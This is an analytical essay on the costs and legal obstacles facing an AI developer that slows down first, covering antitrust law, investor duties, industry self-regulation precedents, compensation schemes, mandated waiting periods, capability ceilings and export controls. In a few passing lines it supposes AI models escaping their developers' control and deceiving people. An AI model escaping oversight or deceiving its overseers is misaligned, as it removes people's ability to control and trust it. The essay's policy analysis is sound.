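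The threshold also depends heavily on the choice of −9. One reader of the essay objected that winning could be worth more than a disaster costs, particularly to a leader who hopes advanced AI will greatly extend human life. If a win is as good as a disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Each developer also estimates *p* for itself, so the most confident developer sees the least reason to wait, and it may be confident because it has misjudged the danger. An essay in Time compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone should walk slowly, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob.

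The danger to a developer itself gives it a real incentive to guard against the very worst outcomes but little incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because much of the damage from those may fall on others, such as Hugging Face.

If the model is roughly right, the developers that fear disaster most should go first, because by their own estimates they have the least to gain from winning. They should also publish what went wrong in their own systems, since a pause alone gives a sceptical rival no evidence of such failures. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that sharing this evidence could change the strategic situation by convincing rivals that they can't count on controlling what they build.

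### Ten percent in both settings

Suppose a country emits 1 billion of the world's 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and cuts its emissions by 10 percent annually for three years. It emits 900, 810 and then 729 million tonnes, which is 561 million fewer in total than without the cuts. Studies of carbon pricing forecast that, on average, 27 percent of such a reduction is offset by higher emissions abroad. At that rate, the world's emissions over the three years fall by about 410 million tonnes, or 0.34 percent.

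At $50 per tonne avoided, the country pays $13.6 billion in the third year. That is a little over three months' growth for a $2.5 trillion economy growing at 2 percent a year. The country keeps its rank unless the next-largest economy was within about half a percent of its size.

Now suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and slows its capability growth by 10 percent. After three years, A has made 32.4 months of normal progress instead of 36, a delay of 3.6 months. That is close to the country's delay, but B caught up with A after 30 months and is now about 18 days ahead.

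The gap looks larger when measured by what the models can do. Anthropic reported in June that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow 512-fold in three years, compared with 274-fold at A's slower rate, so A's best model could handle tasks only a little over half as long as it would have otherwise. Unlike a small cut in emissions, a small difference in growth compounds.

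The effect on total risk depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes only from the most advanced model, A's restraint delays the danger by three months, because B then takes the lead. If B slowed by 10 percent too, the delay would be 3.6 months and would keep growing.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster every year. If A slows down and reduces its own chance to 0.9 percent, the total risk over three years falls from 5.9 to 5.6 percent, or by about a twentieth. That is proportionally much more than the country achieved, because A is one of two developers and the country emits a fortieth of the total. But if B takes A's customers and speeds up until its own annual risk reaches 1.1 percent, the whole gain disappears. Even if A were perfectly safe and B's annual risk stayed at 1 percent, the three-year risk would be 3 percent.

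These figures are invented, except for the leakage forecast and the doubling time, but they suggest a sensible limit on slowing alone. A could slow by 8 percent for the three years and still finish just ahead of B. To slow by more than that, A would need B to slow as well, or some way to recover what it loses.

| Feature | Does the comparison hold? | What follows for going first |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost, shared benefit | Mostly | Few will volunteer |
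| Past contribution | Partly | A better reason to charge a company than to make it wait |
| Outsiders at risk | Yes | They have the strongest claim on whoever can remove most danger |
| Cheap early steps | Partly | The leader should publish its safety methods |
| How harm builds up | Weakly | A delay needs a plan for using the time |
| Keeping one's place | No | A lone delay should be shorter than the lead |
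| Speed of copying | No | The leader should restrict release and use the months for defence |
| Measurement | Weakly | Inspection should come before a slowdown |
| Number of actors | No, and AI has the advantage | Developers should seek agreement early, while they are few |
| Harm to the actor itself | No, and AI has the advantage if developers believe in the danger | The most worried should start and share their evidence |

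## Agreements among competitors: antitrust, investors and self-regulation

Countries can legally agree to cut their emissions together, but companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, because agreements among rivals to produce less usually harm customers. An agreement removes the competitive disadvantage of going first, but it can expose every participant to lawsuits that a company slowing down alone would not face.

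### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the core of American competition (or *antitrust*) law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers can sue for *treble damages*, three times what they lost. A court can make any one conspirator pay the whole amount.

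Plaintiffs must first show an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that a developer that pauses on its own has not made one. This is true even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory.

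Under antitrust law, competitors can have an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to restrict cheap showings of their films. They largely complied. Although nobody had proved that the distributors spoke to each other, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part anyway.

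Judges then choose between two tests. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to good motives or results. Judges assess most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of test often decides the case, because plaintiffs lose nearly all rule-of-reason cases.

A joint slowdown risks per se treatment because it resembles a restriction of output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act was meant to prohibit. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because college football teams have to agree on some rules to play at all. AI developers would find that argument harder to make, since each can build a model without its rivals' consent.

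A concern for safety may not help competitors much in defending an agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to careless and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges couldn't reopen the question. The argument that racing makes AI dangerous is uncomfortably similar. Even under the rule of reason, judges weigh effects on competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe for people who aren't customers doesn't clearly count as one.

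Governments have also taken action against agreements to improve products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement to slow AI development could look much like these, although it would be meant to protect the public and these harmed it.

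### Sharing information, standards or a pace

| What rivals share | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information | A method for detecting deception, or a report of an escaped agent | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| A standard | The same hacking test before every release | Moderate, depending on who writes it and whom it excludes |
| A pace | A common limit on training, or a joint six-week wait | High |

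Companies can use a safety standard to hurt a competitor. In the 1970s, people connected with a leading maker of boiler controls used their positions in an engineering society to get the society to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe. The competitor lost sales, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A group of leading AI developers would invite the same complaint if it wrote a safety test that only its own models could pass.

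Felstead analyses a proposal for *coordinated pausing* that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar work until adequate precautions are in place. The legal risk depends on how they arrange this:

- If each developer decides for itself, without any understanding with the others, there is little risk.
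- If they sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable, and a court might well find the contract illegal per se.
- If each makes its own contract with the same auditor, the independent tests give them an argument for the rule of reason, but one company's failure still suppresses another's output.
- If a law requires the pause, they don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The auditor's version contains two promises: A will stop if its own model fails, and A will stop if B's model fails. A could make just the first promise with little legal risk, but then A would stop while B carried on, and A alone would bear the competitive loss. The second promise would reduce that loss for whoever has to stop first, but it is the legally dangerous one.

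Existing safe harbours have the same gap. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and the companies can limit their liability to actual instead of treble damages. The three developers in the earlier example could probably run a shared safety laboratory this way. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. In 2015, Congress also exempted the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 policy statement on the same subject is a useful model for sharing technical warnings, but doesn't necessarily cover coordination on pace or release dates.

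In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on working with competitors. A company can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review*, a statement of whether the department intends to challenge it. Rivals may also lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government. July's statement asking the federal government to help with pacing therefore carried much less legal risk than a private deal would have.

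### Four subscribers sue

On September 18, 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent individual Americans who have bought subscriptions to these products since September 12, the day of Amodei's essay on pacing. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they make a single claim, under Section 1, and seek treble damages and an injunction.

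The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports and contains no leaked emails, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and alleges that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies that day were the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

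The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly in private since July, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, though he said the work was about safety.

The alleged harm is a subscription that costs the same but improves more slowly. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes each subscription worth 5 percent less. Subscribers would lose $50 million a month, and the companies would owe $150 million for each month after trebling, which they could afford. An injunction would matter more to anyone who hopes for a joint slowdown. It would forbid common limits on the speed of development, computing power and release dates, according to Arab48's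 *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was the kind of step they say they would allow. They object only to collective restraint replacing individual accountability, which Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* quotes them as calling a "shortcut". They do not claim that the danger is invented. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, as saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety.

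There is little evidence so far of an agreement about pace, because no company said how much it would slow. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged deal hasn't yet affected any product. *Interstate Circuit* may help them, though, because each executive knew that the plan depended on the others. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see the working group's records, much may depend on what the group discussed.

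No court has decided whether there was an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a November 16 report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early October, the court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

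Reciprocity can conflict with antitrust law. A first mover does best if its rivals know exactly what it will do and what it wants in return, but giving those details can turn a statement into an offer. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, told investors on a conference call that it would stop undercutting its only serious rival, but would return to a price war if the rival didn't respond in kind. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting the rival to collude by announcing this tit-for-tat strategy, without alleging that the rival had accepted. A developer that announces only its own delay runs much less antitrust risk than one that makes its delay conditional on its rivals delaying too.

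### Does a joint slowdown need an exemption?

Amodei asked for permission to hold certain conversations. By October, AI companies had gone further and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Several former officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine safety work needs none "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But his firm considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation, according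 to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Kanter's point therefore answers Amodei's request well but is a poor answer to the broader request for a common pace.

Other critics suspect that the request for an antitrust exemption is a cover for collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published by the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao call it a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, said a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and regulation that keeps newcomers out.

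They have reason to worry. Suppose companies A and B each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to stop customers from leaving for the other. If both cut this to $6 billion and keep their prices the same, neither loses customers and each saves $4 billion. The public gains only if the slower pace makes the models safer, and the savings give neither company a reason to make sure that it does.

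It is also hard to design a joint slowdown that reduces risk but couldn't serve as a cartel. A pact could do a lot for both safety and its members' profits if outsiders can't quickly take over the work the members give up, but it does little for either if they can. An exemption would therefore be most useful where it is also easiest to abuse, so its conditions matter more than its breadth. Felstead would let companies restrict output only in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. An outside body would also need to decide when the danger has passed, because the companies might prefer to go on saving money.

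Supervised cooperation has a recent precedent. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, under its supervision and with some protection from antitrust suits. Opponents can reply that the suppliers were trying to increase the supply of masks, not to restrict it.

Felstead also argues that legal uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and he thinks fear of regulators may have been the reason. In a clearer case, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation in 2019 of four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than federal rules required. It closed the case some months later without action, but other companies would have learned that voluntary restraint can attract investigators.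 Still, three AI companies worked together for weeks in 2026 without a waiver, so this fear evidently doesn't prevent all cooperation.

The government had granted no waiver by mid-November. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq mentions reports that the department was considering new guidance. The White House Accord gave its signatories no immunity. Guidance or a business review should be enough for exchanging safety information, but without an exemption or a law, developers that want to agree on a pace would be taking a serious legal risk.

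### What directors and investors allow

A developer that slows down alone avoids the antitrust problem but still has to answer to its shareholders. American directors have considerable freedom here because, under the *business judgment rule*, courts don't second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the decision. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued because the Chicago Cubs refused to install floodlights and so earned nothing from night games at home. The team's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois court declined to interfere. A board that delays a model to prevent an accident has a much stronger business reason than the Cubs had.

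This freedom has limits. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled that the directors of Craigslist, a for-profit company, couldn't justify a measure against a minority shareholder by saying they wanted to serve the community rather than make money. The directors of an ordinary company should therefore be prepared to show how a slowdown serves the company's long-term interests. That is easy if the slowdown helps prevent an accident that could bankrupt the company, but harder if it only reduces a small risk to strangers.

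Anthropic and OpenAI are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives a board clearer permission to forgo revenue but doesn't require it to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people an unsafe model would endanger, can sue over how directors balance these interests.

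Courts can also hold directors responsible for neglecting safety. After the two 737 Max crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its board for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million in 2021. A frontier developer's directors could face a similar suit if they ignored repeated escapes by its models.

Anthropic disclosed the coming delay in its prospectus, before investors bought shares. It also warned there of potential existential risks to humanity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Shareholders who read this before buying can hardly claim to be surprised when the company forgoes revenue by waiting, though warning that it might hold back does not commit the company to doing so.

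Investors and staff have other ways to object. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The board lost despite having full legal authority, though the dispute wasn't simply about speed. A long pause would need the support of people who can leave and take their skills or money with them.

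### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

An industry can also try to regulate itself. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies everywhere lost public trust, whether or not their own plants were safe. In 1988 the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, which required every member to accept a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with neighbours.

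In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly. The association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short, and in those years it didn't require outside inspections, so a member could free-ride, enjoying the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants. Later research found that dirtier companies had been more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to gain from a better image.

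Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme, but they also found that membership increased pollution. One explanation is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from ordinary emissions.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators realised that another accident at anyone's plant could lead to all their plants being closed. By the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every operator joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*.

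About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators, then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them in front of the industry's chief executives, who want to avoid ranking last. The operators' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than one per plant a year by the late 1990s. Stricter government rules and the operators' wish to avoid losing a day's sales probably contributed.

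Chemical companies also feared a shared disaster after Bhopal, so that fear can't be the whole explanation. INPO could find out which members were careless and penalise them, and it had a powerful regulator behind it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without enough effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives left. Embarrassment among colleagues worked much better once the government had shown that it would act.

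The White House Accord currently looks more like early Responsible Care. Each company chooses its own auditor, and nobody has said what happens to one that fails an audit. However, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the scheme. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". Having companies check each other would bring it closer to INPO, whose inspectors come partly from other operators.

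Copying INPO would be harder for AI companies. When it began, electric utilities mostly had local monopolies, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs lost no customers to the operator inspecting it. An AI developer would be showing its methods to direct competitors, which is a good reason to use independent evaluators. Penalties also raise an antitrust problem. If the leading developers persuaded chip suppliers to cut off a rival that failed its inspection, the rival could sue them for organising a boycott. An insurer that charged a careless developer more, or a regulator that closed it down, would be much harder to accuse of eliminating a competitor.

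## Ways to repay or equalise the first mover's cost

A government that wants developers to slow down can compensate the first one to wait, or equalise the cost by making its rivals wait too. Compensation can cover the developer's whole loss, but it doesn't slow the rivals. Making rivals wait removes only the part of the loss that arises when they carry on while the developer waits.

### The size of the payment

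Suppose a delay would cost a developer $3 billion if its rivals carried on, but $1 billion if they delayed too, and there is a 40 percent chance that they would. The developer's expected loss is 0.6 × $3 billion + 0.4 × $1 billion, or $2.2 billion. If it cared only about money, it would delay for any payment above that. If it also valued the delay at $500 million as protection against an accident, it would accept anything above $1.7 billion.

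The form of the payment matters too. Each of the three schemes below costs the funder $2.2 billion on average. The figures show the developer's final gain or loss in billions of dollars.

| | Rivals match the delay (40%) | Rivals carry on (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | −3 |
| $2.2 billion in either case | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Repayment of the exact loss | 0 | 0 |
| $3.67 billion, only if rivals carry on | −1 | +0.67 |

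A developer that is repaid exactly what it lost has no financial reason to care whether its rivals follow. Under the last scheme, it would even prefer that they don't. The flat payment leaves it $2 billion better off if they follow, so it still has a reason to persuade them, but it risks losing $800 million.

Every ten-point rise in the chance of a match lowers the necessary payment by $200 million. If a law made the match certain, $1 billion would be enough. In this example, equalising costs removes more than half of the expected loss without public money.

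The funder also has to find out how much the developer is likely to lose, which the developer knows better than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate. The developer might have had to delay anyway, perhaps because it was short of chips, in which case the public would be paying for a delay that would have happened without the money.

### Grants, contracts, chips and profits

The simplest method is for taxpayers to fund safety work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, less than a twentieth of the payment in the example. A public testing centre makes safety cheaper, but it gives developers little reason to go first because it also helps those that haven't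 slowed down.

Grants to individual developers would reward a first step more directly, but companies could relabel ordinary research as safety work. Zhao Chen and three other economists estimated in 2021 that when China offered companies a tax cut for research spending, relabelling accounted for about a quarter of the reported increase.

Government agencies could instead prefer to buy from developers that meet a higher safety standard. Taxpayers would pay if the preferred model was more expensive or less capable, and rivals would lose sales. At a profit margin of 25 percent, a developer would need $8.8 billion of extra sales to make up for a $2.2 billion loss, so this method suits cheaper first steps, such as better monitoring. It also needs a reliable test of whether developers meet the standard. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy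 Star efficiency standard, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to adopt it. But in 2010, government investigators invented 20 products and got Energy Star certification for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied subsidies for computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). In their model, each company divides its spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps it beat its rivals. A big enough subsidy to a single company could make a disaster as unlikely as the government wished. Smaller subsidies typically helped if they went to a company that took safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often did harm if it took safety only somewhat more seriously. A government would therefore have to know how large this difference was, and every applicant would claim that it was large.

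Companies can also easily divert computing power. Suppose a developer uses 90 units to make its models more capable and 10 for safety, and the government gives it 10 free units for safety. If the developer moves its own 10 units to capability work, it does no more safety research than before and has a ninth more computing power for capability work, at public expense. To prevent this, the government would have to require the developer to keep its own 10 units on safety.

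*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies pledge in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The proposal was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, but such a pledge also makes it less costly to fall behind, because the winner keeps less. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

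If the world's output is $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion. Suppose only the winner of the race earns anything, and a delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. The delay would then cost the developer $24 billion on average without the pledge and $21.5 billion with it, so this schedule would remove only about a tenth of the first-mover cost. Pledging a much larger share would remove more, but the winner could move profits into a company outside the pledge, and a company that rich might be able to ignore its promise.

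The money would also go to the public instead of to the developer that waited. Rivals could agree to share profits, but in 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that did this.

A government could avoid that problem by collecting and distributing the money itself. Since 1992 Sweden has charged large boilers for the nitrogen oxides they emit and returned the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so plants that are cleaner than average make money and dirtier ones lose it. If developer A waits while B and C carry on, the government could charge B and C $1.1 billion each and give A the $2.2 billion. Taxpayers would pay nothing, and B and C would have a reason to wait too. Sweden can measure nitrogen oxides in a chimney, but nobody has a comparable instrument for the danger of an AI model, so the charge would have to depend on something simpler,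 such as whether a developer observed a waiting period.

### Amodei's waiting period

The charge still lets a rich developer pay to carry on. In his essay of November 30, 2026, which also announced Anthropic's own delay, Amodei asks Congress to remove that option. Ya Libnan quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed voluntary steps such as the White House Accord but argued that even one company abandoning its commitments could endanger the public.

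He set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training powerful models, using them internally or releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

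Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The more a new model speeds up research, the more progress a developer loses by waiting. If the model doubles the speed, a 90-day wait loses 90 days of progress at the old pace. A developer waiting alone could then lose a three-month lead by waiting on a single model, which is why Anthropic could try a 14-day wait by itself but would find a 90-day one much harder. Freedom Bunker points out that a 60- to 90-day wait would be a large share of any American company's lead. But if every rival has to wait equally long after its own new model, and the models speed up research equally, the gaps between the companies stay the same.

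The law's wording could easily undo this. Anthropic's voluntary rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz. If Congress used the same words and measured the frontier across the whole industry, the leader would have to wait after every major model. The second-place company could catch up without waiting, because its models would only match existing ones. A fixed threshold for capability or computing power would treat the two companies more equally.

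Companies could also evade the wait by using a new model just before its training officially ends, or by describing capability research as safety research if a law exempted safety research, as Anthropic's rule does. Evaluators inside the company might catch both tricks. The penalty would also have to be large. The June draft bill, which contains no waiting period, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, ignoring a 90-day wait would cost $90 million for a single violation, and a developer that expected to lose $1 billion by waiting would rather pay the fine.

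The power to block models helps a cautious developer in a different way, by letting the government stop rivals from releasing a model as dangerous as the one it held back. That protection depends on how readily the government would use the power. Under the bill Anthropic circulated in October, officials could block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Officials could rarely prove before a release that a danger was imminent, so the October version would give a cautious developer little protection.

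Some critics think even the November proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is a fair criticism of how much risk the wait removes, but it matters less to whether the wait is fair to the first mover, since even a short wait costs rivals equally. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Their plan would equalise costs among American developers more completely.

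Congress is far from passing either version. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Those duties would spread the cost of paperwork and audits fairly evenly, but they wouldn't require a developer to delay when a rival does.

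### OpenAI's shared ceiling

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wrote that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

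A shared ceiling, unlike a shared wait, can erase the leader's lead. Suppose A reaches the limit ten weeks before B, and the required safeguards take six months to develop. B catches up while A is stuck, so B loses less than A, and the two start level when the limit rises. The ceiling still protects a cautious developer from being overtaken, but the leader has more reason to resist it than a wait. Amodei's power to block training would have the same effect if it kept the leader at a fixed level.

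The companies would also need a common way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. *Log-perplexity* is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction.

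The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test made from OpenAI's own code, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 37 and 40 percent for the correct token. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent. He proposed a common limit that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

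One serious weakness of the measure is that it covers only pretraining, although later training and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models improved greatly. A developer near the limit could therefore stop improving its score and put all its computing power into reinforcement learning.

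Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln *p* adding up to 19 for each. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, they score 0.76 and 0.95 per token. A limit of 0.8 would stop only the first. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the score per byte instead, which would solve this problem. The choice of text would still matter. OpenAI's models may be unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code, and a rival that obtained the test could train on it.

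Publishing the scores was itself a first move that put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because it showed competitors how far the company had got. Microsoft replied with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It could compare the scores directly because it had access to OpenAI's test and divides text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its scores too, but thought securities law might prevent it until at least December 14 because the company had only just gone public.

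However, a measure without a limit doesn't relieve anyone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. An agreement also wouldn't bind anyone who declined to join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* casts doubt on whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept a cap on perplexity. Companies that privately agreed on a cap would also be setting a common pace, which is risky under antitrust law.

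### Export controls for those outside

Amodei's law could apply to every American developer but no Chinese one. He therefore wants to combine it with tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thinks would "get the best of both worlds". The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act as bills he supports for this purpose.

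Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers, and a law slows the Americans to two-thirds of their normal speed for a year, so they make eight months of progress. If the Chinese make twelve months of progress in that year, the American lead shrinks to five months. If export controls hold the Chinese to ten, the lead shrinks to seven. Export controls can therefore reduce how much of the lead an American slowdown gives up, even if they only slow Chinese development.

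Chipmakers bear part of the cost of the controls through lost sales. Chinese developers can try to evade the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. They can also reduce their need for chips through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation.

It is hard to tell how well such controls work. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese developers might have come even closer with more American chips. Chip controls also can't stop American customers from downloading Chinese models, which Freedom Bunker says are up to 30 times cheaper than American ones. If a slowdown made American models less attractive, some customers would probably switch.

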